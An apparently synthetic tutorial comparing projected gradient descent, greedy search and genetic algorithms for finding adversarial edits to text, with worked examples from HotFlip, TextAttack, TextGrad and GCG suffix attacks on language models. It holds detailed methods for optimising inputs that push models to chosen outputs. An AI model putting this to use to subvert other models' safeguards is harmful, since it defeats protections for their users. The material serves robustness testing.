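# Searching for adversarial edits in text: projected gradient descent, greedy search and genetic algorithms compared

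## Adversarial edits in text and three ways to search for them

An adversarial edit is a small change to an input text, within stated limits, that makes a model's output wrong or steers the model to an output the tester chose in advance. Testers look for such edits to measure how robust text models are. A text can change only by whole characters or words, so finding an edit means searching through a large set of candidate texts. Researchers have used three families of optimiser for this search: projected gradient descent, greedy search and genetic algorithms. They differ in what access to the model they need and how they pick the next text to try.

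*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained to sort news items into four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. The network classified a report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as World with 57% confidence. Changing one letter in the phrase "a mood of optimism", so that "mood" became "mooP", changed the label to Science and Technology with 95% confidence. Replacing a whole word can have the same effect. In *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a film-review classifier changes its label for a comment on an actor's performance from positive to negative when "perfect" becomes "spotless". An edit counts as adversarial only if the correct label stays the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes the opinion expressed, so it is not a mistake for the classifier to change its label.

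### Why testers look for adversarial edits

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing models against adversarial changes. The first is that some systems face real adversaries, such as spammers who gain when a filter takes their messages for ordinary ones. The second is that the gap between people and machines under small changes measures progress separately from ordinary accuracy. The third is that random testing can miss rare failures, which matters even when nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but a search directed towards failures can find one. Developers can also train the model on the edits found this way to make it more robust.

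One working edit proves that the model fails within the stated limits, but a search that finds nothing may have been too weak. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states that robustness measured by an attack is an upper bound on robustness in the true worst case. If a search finds working edits for 60 of 100 texts, the model is robust on at most 40 of them. A better search could lower that number, so the measurement depends on the optimiser as well as the model.

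### What the optimiser works with

Some models read text character by character, but most current language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To do arithmetic on a character or token, the model starts from a one-hot vector, a list as long as the alphabet or vocabulary with a 1 in that item's position and 0s elsewhere. In an alphabet of a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers picks out the item's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. The news classifier used an embedding of 25 numbers for each character.

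The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given answer. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. In the Soweto example, the loss on the correct label, World, starts at about 0.56. After the edit, the model gives World a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input number, and it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Computing the output and the loss takes one forward pass through the network, and computing the whole gradient takes one additional backward pass.

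Some testers cannot get gradients. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, and black-box attacks as those made with minimal or no knowledge, perhaps only the ability to send queries. For an optimiser, white-box access includes gradients, while black-box access gives only outputs, so each query evaluates the model on one candidate text. A white-box search should in principle be at least as strong as a black-box one, since it has all the same information and more. But a defence can distort the gradients so that a gradient-based search fails even though the adversarial edits still exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that black-box queries can get around such a defence.

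With these terms the search becomes one optimisation problem. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for such optimisers, write it in a form that for a single input reads

$$t^* = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p \oplus t \oplus s),\, y\big)$$

Here $t$ is the text the tester controls, $p$ and $s$ are the fixed text before and after it, $\oplus$ joins them, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $y$ is the output the tester wants. A tester who would accept any wrong answer instead raises the loss on the correct label. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains every text the perturbation budget allows, and a separate search budget limits the work spent exploring it.

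### Projected gradient descent on images

Projected gradient descent (PGD) came to text from image classification, where the inputs suit it well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to look for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed limit for each pixel. Each iteration has two parts, a gradient step and a projection:

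$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The inner part takes the current image $x^t$, computes the gradient of the loss on the correct label $y$, and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The network's parameters, $\theta$, do not change. The word "descent" fits because raising the loss lowers its negative. The outer part, $\Pi$, is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region $x+\mathcal{S}$ to the nearest point inside it.

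For the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset, Mądry and colleagues took steps of size 2 and kept every pixel value within 8 of its original. A value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Each step updates all pixels at once, so a few iterations can change the whole image.

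Their figures also show how much a robustness score depends on the search. They trained one network to resist such changes, and it classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

A longer search would probably not have lowered the score much further. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

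### Why the method fails directly on text

Changing a pixel value from 100 to 102 gives another valid value, but there are no valid values between two letters. In a toy alphabet of d, P and q, the letter d is (1, 0, 0) and P is (0, 1, 0). Half a step from d to P gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is not a letter. The network can still compute a loss for this vector, because its first layer returns the average of the two letters' embeddings. An unconstrained gradient method can therefore reach an excellent loss at a point that corresponds to no text.

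Projecting back to the nearest real letter after every step does not solve the problem. A small step from d might reach (0.9, 0.1, 0), whose nearest letter is d, so the search returns to d every time. A step long enough to reach P relies on the slope at d, which may change along the way. Numbering the letters does not help either. In the standard computer code d is 100 and e is 101, but 100.5 is not a letter, and letters with neighbouring numbers need not have similar effects on a model.

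Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors and used it to estimate the effect of each possible swap. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) therefore go too far in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* when they conclude that one cannot compute the gradient with respect to words because words are discrete. Discreteness is a problem because small steps along the gradient do not lead to other texts.

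An image attack can also spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels and stay invisible, whereas a reader can see every changed word in a text. Limits on text edits therefore usually cap the number of changed positions, and the optimiser has to choose both where to edit and what to put there. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) names the strong coupling between these two choices, and the need for the edited text to read fluently, as obstacles to a PGD for text.

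If gradients are awkward, one might try every text. Suppose a tester may add five characters to a prompt, the limit that Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, set for an image generator. With 95 printable characters to choose from (the unaccented letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space), there are

$$95^5 = 7{,}737{,}809{,}375$$

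possible strings, about 7.7 billion. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take about 90 days for one prompt, and a sixth character would multiply that by 95. Shorter edits are another matter. Three free characters give 857,375 strings, which the same machine would get through in under fifteen minutes, so a tester can find the true optimum there and see how close an optimiser came to it. From five characters on, the search has to leave most candidates untried.

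### The three families

Morris and colleagues divide an attack on a text model into four components: a goal function that determines whether an edit has succeeded, constraints on which edits are valid, a transformation that generates candidate edits, and a search method for selecting among them. Projected gradient descent, greedy search and genetic algorithms are search methods. Two published attacks may also differ in other components, such as their lists of permitted synonyms, so a difference in their success may not come from the search method.

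Ben-Tov and Sharif group current search methods by the information they use: gradient-based token swaps, continuous relaxation, and methods that only query the loss. PGD on text is a form of continuous relaxation, and genetic search is a query-only method. Greedy search can be gradient-based or query-only, depending on how it scores candidates.

**Projected gradient descent** works on a table of weights instead of a text. For five free characters, the table has a row for each position and a column for each of the 95 candidate characters. The weights in a row are non-negative and sum to 1, so a row may be 60% "a" and 40% "k". Allowing fractional values in a one-hot vector is called relaxation. The permitted rows form a simplex whose corners are the one-hot vectors. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass on the blended input, which requires white-box access. The optimiser then shifts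 all 475 weights at once in the direction that improves the loss and projects each row back onto the simplex. Hou and colleagues add a second set of weights that determines which positions of an existing text to edit. The tester has a text only after the weights are converted to actual characters, and its loss may be worse than that of the blend. This difference is called the rounding gap.

**Greedy search** keeps one real text at a time. It scores the permitted single edits, makes the best one, and repeats from the result. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to score. Exact scoring runs the model on every candidate and needs only black-box access with a numerical score. For example, filling five positions one after another from 95 characters takes 5 × 95 = 475 queries. Gradient scoring estimates the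 effect of all swaps from a single backward pass, which takes much less computation but needs white-box access and assumes that the loss is roughly linear near the current text. Many greedy methods also reduce the number of queries with an importance ranking, which orders positions by their influence on the output, and edit the most influential first. A plain greedy search does not revisit its choices, so it can miss two edits that work only as a pair. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best *b* partial solutions instead of one.

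**Genetic search** keeps a population of complete candidate texts, sixty of them in the experiments of Alzantot and colleagues. It needs only black-box access to the model's outputs and their confidence scores. Each candidate's fitness is the probability that the model gives to the label the tester wants. To make the next generation, the algorithm draws pairs of parents at random, favouring fitter candidates. Crossover builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and mutation then changes a word in the child. Alzantot and colleagues also copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it is not lost. Crossover can combine edits that arose in separate texts, and less fit candidates still have some chance of becoming parents, so the search does not have to build on the best single edit at every step. Because the draws are random, two runs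 on the same input can end with different edits.

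## Choosing the allowed edits, the loss and the budgets

*TextAttack* (Morris et al.) divides an attack into four components: a goal function, a transformation, constraints and a search method. The optimiser supplies only the search method, and a tester has to choose the other three first. The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, the set of texts the optimiser may return.

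Morris and colleagues broke down 16 published attacks in this way, many of which share parts. TextFooler, the greedy attack that replaced "perfect" with "spotless", draws its substitutes from the same kind of word-embedding table as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. A researcher who writes a goal function for translation can use TextFooler to attack a translation model without changing the rest of the attack.

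### The goal and the transformation

For a classifier, the tester chooses between an untargeted goal, which is met by any wrong label, and a targeted goal, which is met by only one chosen label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels. In the Soweto example, which has four news labels, any of three labels would meet the untargeted goal, so it is never harder to reach than a targeted one. Models that write text need other goals. A tester may require every word of a translation to change, or require its BLEU score, which measures how much its short runs of words overlap with those of a reference text, to fall below a limit.

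The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the search meets the goal. Testers normally attack only the texts that the model classifies correctly, so the success rate and the accuracy under attack need not add up to 100%. If a model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly and the search succeeds on 60 of those, the success rate is 67% and the accuracy under attack is 30%.

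Transformations work on characters, words or added text. Character transformations insert, delete or replace letters, or swap two neighbours, which imitates typing errors. Word transformations need a source of substitutes. A thesaurus such as WordNet supplies synonyms, and an embedding table supplies words with similar vectors. A masked language model, trained to fill gaps in sentences, supplies words that fit the context but may change the meaning. Hou and colleagues take the model's top predictions at every position from a single pass over the unaltered sentence.

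Adding a suffix leaves the original words unchanged, and the optimiser can choose the new tokens almost freely. Ben-Tov and Sharif use a 20-token suffix in their comparison of optimisers on language models, and exclude only special tokens and characters outside the basic English set. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would give about 3.5 × 10^89 such suffixes.

### Perturbation budgets

The simplest perturbation budget is a number of edits. Hou and colleagues write it with one variable $z_i$ per position, equal to 1 if the optimiser changes that position and 0 if it does not:

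$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} z_i \le k$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text and $k$ is the maximum number of changes. For texts of varying length, testers often set $k$ as a share of the words. A limit of 10% allows two changes in a 20-word review and twenty in a 200-word one. Testers also need to say whether $k$ counts words or tokens, because a model may split one word into several tokens. Hou and colleagues let the attacks they used for comparison change up to 25% of the words. Their own attack could change the same number of tokens, which is an equal or smaller budget.

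Character edits need a finer measure, such as the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Changing "mood" to "mooP" has an edit distance of 1, while changing "perfect" to "spotless" has an edit distance of 6, although it replaces only one word. Testers can combine limits. A sample command in TextAttack's documentation allows an edit distance of up to 12 and changes to at most 75% of the words. In a 20-word review, the 75% limit would permit 15 new words, but two replacements like "perfect" to "spotless" would already reach the edit-distance limit. For a suffix, the budget is its length in tokens.

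Success rates depend heavily on these limits. Hou and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, varying the share of words that could change. Their gradient-based attack, TextGrad, succeeded on 31.6% of texts at a limit of 5%, 56.8% at 10% and 93.5% at 25%. TextFooler succeeded on 14.6%, 42.7% and 82.8% at the same limits. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% at 25%, so comparing it at that limit with TextGrad at 10% would show almost no difference between the two attacks.

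The size of the search space can be worked out exactly for a small case. Take a film review of 20 words that a classifier correctly labels positive. Each word has 10 permitted substitutes, and the tester wants the label to change to negative. Every position can hold its original word or any of its substitutes, which makes 11 options. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the general count for $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each as $(T+1)^W - 1$, where the subtraction removes the original text. For this review it is

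$$11^{20} - 1 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{20}$$

At a thousand queries a second, trying every text would take about 21 billion years. A limit of two edits changes the problem completely. There is one unedited text, there are 20 × 10 = 200 texts with one edit, and there are 190 pairs of positions with 10 × 10 substitutes each:

$$1 + 200 + 190 \times 100 = 19{,}201$$

The same machine would get through these in under 20 seconds, so the tester can check an optimiser against the true optimum, as with three free characters. A limit of 25%, or five words, allows about 1.6 billion texts, which would take more than 18 days to get through. These counts assume that every combination of permitted words is permitted. A constraint on the whole sentence would remove some combinations.

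### Constraints on meaning and grammar

Limiting how much a text changes does not protect its meaning. The edit distance from "good" to "bad" is only 3, half the distance from "perfect" to its near-synonym "spotless". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore add constraints on meaning, on grammar and on how suspicious a text looks to a reader. Their example is Shakespeare's question "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the one on grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks altered, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

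The constraints depend on how the edited text will be used. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while someone reading a pirated document may not care that it has been altered. An edit that preserves the meaning usually preserves the correct label too. But if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the correct label.

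An optimiser examines thousands of candidates, too many for a person to check, so testers use automatic scores with thresholds. To check meaning, they compare the embeddings of the old and new words, or encode both sentences and compare the resulting vectors. To check grammar, they can require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, or run a grammar checker. Testers set the thresholds by judgement. Yoo and colleagues, for example, set a minimum of 0.9 for each of their three similarity scores, based on evidence that high thresholds keep meanings close.

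A looser threshold raises the success rate by itself. Every text that passes a strict rule also passes a looser one, so an exhaustive search can't do worse under the looser rule, and a search that samples the space will usually do better. In some of the new candidates, the edits change the correct label, but the goal function still counts a changed prediction as a success. Morris and colleagues measured the effect by keeping TextFooler's search process, tightening its similarity thresholds to match human readers' judgements and adding a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

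### Varying the search space and the search method separately

Morris and colleagues found that genetic search produced more working edits than greedy search when both had the same constraints. The original papers had used different ones. In 2019, TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate for their greedy search than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their genetic attack, but TextFooler accepted substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack, by Morris and colleagues' account, required at least 0.75.

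Changing the search space alone can produce differences this large. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, and it succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of texts depending on the source of substitutes and the constraints. They conclude that researchers should test a new search method in the search space of the method it is meant to improve on. TextAttack's developers likewise advise against directly comparing its ready-made versions of published attacks, because the thresholds differ.

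Keeping the search space the same for every method requires care in the code. Yoo and colleagues noticed that crossover in the original implementation of genetic search could produce texts that were never checked against the constraints. A child combines edits from both parents, so it may fall below the similarity threshold for the whole sentence even if each parent is acceptable. Genetic search would then search a larger space than the other methods. Yoo and colleagues changed the code to check every child, retry crossover up to 20 times and use one of the parents if no valid child appears.

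### The loss

A goal function returns only yes or no, and early in a search nearly every candidate gets a no. The loss tells the optimiser which of the failures came closest. Yoo and colleagues score a candidate text $x'$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(x') = 1 - F_y(x')$$

where $F_y(x')$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. The usual loss on that label, $-\log F_y(x')$, is called cross-entropy. For a search that only ranks candidates, the two are interchangeable, since both rise whenever the probability falls.

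The probability of the correct label and the cross-entropy give a gradient method different gradients. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label, a small change in that label's logit changes the probability at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and the cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$ both rates are about 0.01, so a very confident model gives a weak gradient at the start. At $p = 0.01$ the rate for the probability is again about 0.01 but the rate for the cross-entropy is 0.99, so cross-entropy is steepest long after the attack has succeeded, when a steep gradient is least useful to the tester.

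Neither loss shows whether the attack has succeeded when there are more than two labels. Suppose a news classifier with four labels gives the correct label 40%. If another label has 45%, the prediction is wrong and the attack has worked. If the other three have 20% each, the loss is the same but the prediction is still right.

Hou and colleagues use a margin loss to avoid this. With $Z_i$ for the logit of label $i$, it is

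$$\ell(x') = \max\Big\{Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; 0\Big\}$$

The optimiser minimises the margin loss, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, or zero if the correct label no longer scores highest. For the 20-word review, the loss might change as follows.

| Text | Logits (positive, negative) | Probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
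|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 0.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| One edit | 0.9, 1.1 | 45% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two edits | 0.1, 2.1 | 12% | 2.13 | 0 |

Once one edit has changed the label, a second edit that makes the model more confident in its mistake still raises the cross-entropy but does not lower the margin loss. If the objective also includes a fluency term, as in TextGrad, an optimiser that maximises cross-entropy will therefore keep sacrificing fluency to increase the loss, while one that minimises the margin loss has only the fluency term left to improve.

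An edit found by stopping at zero may only just work, and a small numerical difference between two runs of the model could undo it. A tester can require a larger lead. In one variant that Ben-Tov and Sharif tried on language models, the margin loss stays active until the wanted token beats all others by 5 logits.

Some models return an embedding instead of a label, for example to match a search query with documents. The loss is then usually the cosine similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

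$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The tester lowers the cosine similarity between the edited text's embedding and the original's, or raises its similarity to a chosen embedding. No cosine value marks success, so the loss can keep improving as long as the search runs, and the tester needs a separate test of success. For retrieval models, Ben-Tov and Sharif count how often the edited passage appears in the top ten results.

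For a language model that writes text, the tester can fix a target output and minimise the sum of its tokens' cross-entropies. The model is given the earlier target tokens when it predicts the next one, so the loss takes little compute, but lowering it need not bring the model closer to generating the target. For example, suppose the target has five tokens and the model always writes its most probable token. If the target tokens have probabilities of 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% and 30%, the loss is 1.24, and the model may well write a different last token. If all five probabilities are 75%, the loss is higher (1.44), but the model is certain to write the target.

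This loss keeps falling as each probability approaches 100%, even after the model starts producing the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif include a clamped version that sets a token's loss to zero once its probability passes 60%. No other token can then be more probable, so the optimiser can be used to improve the tokens that are still wrong. In the example above, the clamped loss is 1.20 for the first set of probabilities and 0 for the second.

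The loss also limits which optimisers can be used. A gradient method needs a loss with a usable gradient and access to the quantities the loss is computed from. A query-only method can minimise any numerical score, including a grade that a second language model gives to the output.

### Search budgets

Testers limit an optimiser's work by capping queries, steps, time or floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications in a computation. Queries are a natural unit when the tester reaches the model over a network and pays for each call. Searches often return to a text they have already tried, so a query count that includes repeats will be higher than one that leaves them out. TextAttack stores earlier outputs to avoid running the model again on the same text, and Morris and colleagues found that this alone made the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues five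 times faster.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing optimisers because each method defines a step differently. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses a gradient to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as about twice the compute of a forward pass, so computing one gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes. The totals below use this count for 100 steps at published settings.

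| Search | Work in one step | 100 steps, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, taking the swap with the best gradient estimate (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 1 gradient | 300 |
| Random swaps without a gradient (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 32 candidates | 3,200 |
| TextGrad, averaging sampled gradients (Hou and colleagues) | 20 gradients | 6,000 |
| GCG (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | 1 gradient, 128 candidates | 13,100 |
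| GCG (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 1 gradient, 512 candidates | 51,500 |
| Query-only search with a stored pool of texts (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 1,024 candidates | 102,400 |

The largest search in the table takes more than 300 times as much computation as the smallest. The two GCG rows differ by a factor of four, although they use the same algorithm.

Elapsed time includes all of this work, but it also depends on the hardware and the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 500 steps of GCG in two implementations with identical settings on the same type of graphics processor. The two reached nearly the same loss, but one took about 60 minutes on average and the other about 149. The slower program repeatedly cleared the processor's memory cache, which does not affect the quality of the search.

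FLOPs avoid that problem. For a model with $N$ parameters reading $L$ tokens, Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate a forward pass at

$$C_{\mathrm{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens needs about 1.6 trillion FLOPs per forward pass, and one GCG step with 128 candidates needs about 210 trillion. If the 20-word review comes to 25 tokens and its classifier has 100 million parameters, a forward pass takes only 5 billion. Trying all 19,201 texts with at most two edits would then cost about 96 trillion FLOPs, less than half of that one GCG step.

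Ben-Tov and Sharif stop each run in their comparison of language-model attacks at 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, enough for about 187,500 forward passes in the 8-billion-parameter example. This total includes the FLOPs of any second model the search uses to propose candidates. Two searches with equal FLOPs can still take very different times, because a processor can evaluate 512 candidates from one step in parallel, whereas 512 successive gradient steps must run one after another.

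Average query counts and compute also depend on whether they include failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues report the average number of queries per successfully attacked text. An optimiser that succeeds only on easy texts can therefore appear efficient, because the average leaves out its long, failed searches. Ehghaghi and colleagues average over every attempt, up to the first success or the end of the budget, and plot the success rate against the FLOPs used so far. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another only on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts, but their curves are far apart.

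## Projected gradient descent over substitution candidates

The search can start once a tester has fixed the allowed edits, the loss and the budgets. The clearest version of projected gradient descent for text is TextGrad, which Hou and colleagues built to attack text classifiers. It replaces words in a text with words from a prepared list of candidates. As in attacks on images, each iteration is a gradient step followed by a projection.

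### Weights for positions and candidates

TextGrad describes an edited text with two sets of variables. The first is the $z_i$ of the perturbation budget, which mark the positions to change. The second decides what goes into the position. If position $i$ has $m$ candidates $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$, then $u_i$ is a one-hot vector of length $m$ that marks the chosen one. With $x_i$ for the original word, position $i$ of the edited text holds

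$$x_i^{\mathrm{adv}} = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

If $z_i = 0$, the original word stays and $u_i$ has no effect. If $z_i = 1$, the candidate that $u_i$ marks replaces it. Two constraints apply:

$$\sum_i z_i \le k, \qquad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The relaxation keeps both constraints but lets every variable take any value from 0 to 1, with the relaxed variables written $\tilde z$ and $\tilde u$. For the 20-word film review with 10 substitutes per word, the optimiser adjusts 20 position weights and 200 candidate weights. The permitted region is convex, so a straight line between two permitted points never leaves it. Every point outside the region therefore projects to exactly one nearest permitted point.

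The candidates come from a masked language model, and Hou and colleagues filter them before the search starts. They allow changes only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They exclude very common words such as "the", fragments of words, and any candidate that WordNet lists as an antonym of the original. For each classifier, they use the masked model it was built from, so the candidates are tokens in the classifier's vocabulary.

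### Drawing texts to get a gradient

Because of the rounding gap, TextGrad computes the loss on real texts instead of on a weighted blend of words. It treats the weights as probabilities and samples 20 texts from them at every step. In each sample, $z_i$ is 1 with probability $\tilde z_i$, and candidate $j$ is chosen at position $i$ with probability $\tilde u_{ij}$.

Suppose the word at one position is "perfect" and its candidates are "spotless", "ideal" and "complete", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the position weight is 0.4, a draw has a 60% chance of keeping "perfect". It has a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of replacing it with "spotless", a 12% chance of using "ideal" and an 8% chance of using "complete".

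The drawing step has no usable derivative, because its output jumps between 0 and 1. TextGrad computes the gradient at each drawn text, with respect to the 0s and 1s that define it, and applies the average to the weights:

$$g_z = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla_{z}\, \ell\big(z^{(r)}, u^{(r)}\big), \qquad g_u = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla_{u}\, \ell\big(z^{(r)}, u^{(r)}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $R$ is the number of draws. The backward pass treats the sampling step as if it left the weights unchanged. Hou and colleagues compare this to the straight-through estimator, an established technique for training networks with binary units.

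Each of the 20 gradients is computed from one real text and gives a linear estimate of how other edits would change the loss. HotFlip uses the same kind of estimate to choose a swap. Averaging 20 independent draws reduces the random variation by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but does not remove the error from treating the loss as linear.

Under the formula for the edited text, the gradient for the candidates at a position is multiplied by $z_i$, so a draw that leaves "perfect" in place gives no information about its three candidates. With a position weight of 0.4, about 8 of the 20 draws give information about the candidates at that position. If a budget of two edits is spread evenly over the 20 words of the review, each position weight is 0.1 and only two of the 20 draws do so on average. The position weights get a gradient from every draw, because that gradient depends on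 the difference between the candidate drawn for the position and the original word. A position whose weight has fallen to zero can therefore come back into use.

### The update and the candidate projection

With the two gradients in hand, TextGrad updates both sets of weights:

$$\tilde z_t = \Pi_{\mathcal C_1}\big(\tilde z_{t-1} - \eta_z\, g_z\big), \qquad \tilde u_t = \Pi_{\mathcal C_2}\big(\tilde u_{t-1} - \eta_u\, g_u\big)$$

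Here $\eta_z$ and $\eta_u$ are the step sizes. $\Pi_{\mathcal C_1}$ maps the position weights to the nearest point within the budget, and $\Pi_{\mathcal C_2}$ projects the candidate weights at each position onto their simplex. No constraint links the position weights to the candidate weights, or the candidate weights at one position to those at another, so the program can compute each projection separately.

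Suppose the three candidates for "perfect" have weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.4, −0.2, 0.3). Raising a weight with a negative gradient should lower the loss. With a step size of 1, subtracting the gradient from the weights gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). These numbers are not valid weights because they sum to 1.3 and one of them is negative.

Subtracting the excess of 0.3 equally, 0.1 from each of the three weights, gives (0.8, 0.4, −0.2), which sums to 1 but still has a negative entry. The third weight therefore has to be 0. The other two sum to 1.4, so subtracting 0.2 from each gives the projection, (0.7, 0.3, 0). Equal shares keep the projection as close as possible to the original point because distance depends on squared changes. Subtracting 0.2 from each of two weights adds 0.08 to the squared distance, while subtracting 0.4 from one of them would add 0.16.

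A program needs a rule for deciding which weights become 0. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) gives a short one. Sort the weights from largest to smallest, as $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, and for each $j$ compute

$$w_j + \frac{1}{j}\Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{j} w_i\Big)$$

This is the value the $j$-th weight would have if only the first $j$ were kept and all were shifted by the same amount to sum to 1. The results for the example are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2. The second is the last positive result, so the program keeps the first two weights, adds (1 − 1.4)/2 = −0.2 to each and sets the rest to 0. Sorting is nearly all of the computation, and for 10 or 50 candidates it takes negligible time compared with a pass through the classifier.

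A simpler repair is to set the negative entry to 0 and divide the others by their sum, which gives about (0.64, 0.36, 0). These weights are valid but lie farther from the unprojected point than the true projection does (0.311 versus 0.300).

### Projecting the position weights onto the budget

The position weights have an upper limit on their sum instead of a fixed total. The projection first clips each weight, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1. If the clipped weights sum to $k$ or less, they are the answer, and the optimiser is free to use fewer edits than the budget allows. Otherwise the program subtracts a threshold $\mu$ from every unclipped weight and then clips:

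$$\tilde z_i = \min\big(\max(z'_i - \mu,\ 0),\ 1\big), \quad \text{with } \mu > 0 \text{ such that } \sum_i \tilde z_i = k$$

Here $z'_i$ is the weight after the gradient step. The formula comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), who proved it in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* for a search that decides which links in a graph to add or remove.

The program finds the threshold $\mu$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. The upper end of the interval is the largest weight, which sets every position to 0 and makes the sum too small. The lower end is the smallest weight minus 1, which sets every position to 1 and makes the sum at least $k$. For example, suppose five positions have weights of 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 after a gradient step and the budget is two edits. Clipping alone gives a sum of 2.7, so the program searches for $\mu$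 between −1.1 and 1.3, starting from the middle.

| Threshold tried | Weights after subtracting and clipping | Sum | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2.4 | raise |
| 0.7 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | lower |
| 0.4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.6 | lower |
| 0.25 | 1, 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | 2.0 | stop |

Bisection finds the exact value here, which is rare, but 12 halvings would narrow this interval to less than 0.001. The projection makes the first position certain to be edited, rules out the last two, and divides the probability of the remaining edit between the second and third.

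### Step size

The step size controls how much a single gradient changes the weights. Suppose the gradient for the three candidates is reversed, to (0.3, −0.2, −0.4), so that it favours "complete", which starts with the lowest weight. With a step size of 0.01, twenty steps along this gradient take the weights from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). "Spotless" still has the highest weight, as it would after twenty steps of any size below 0.02. A single step of size 1 gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), so "complete" has the highest weight. When the steps are too small, the final texts are little better than texts drawn at random using the starting weights.

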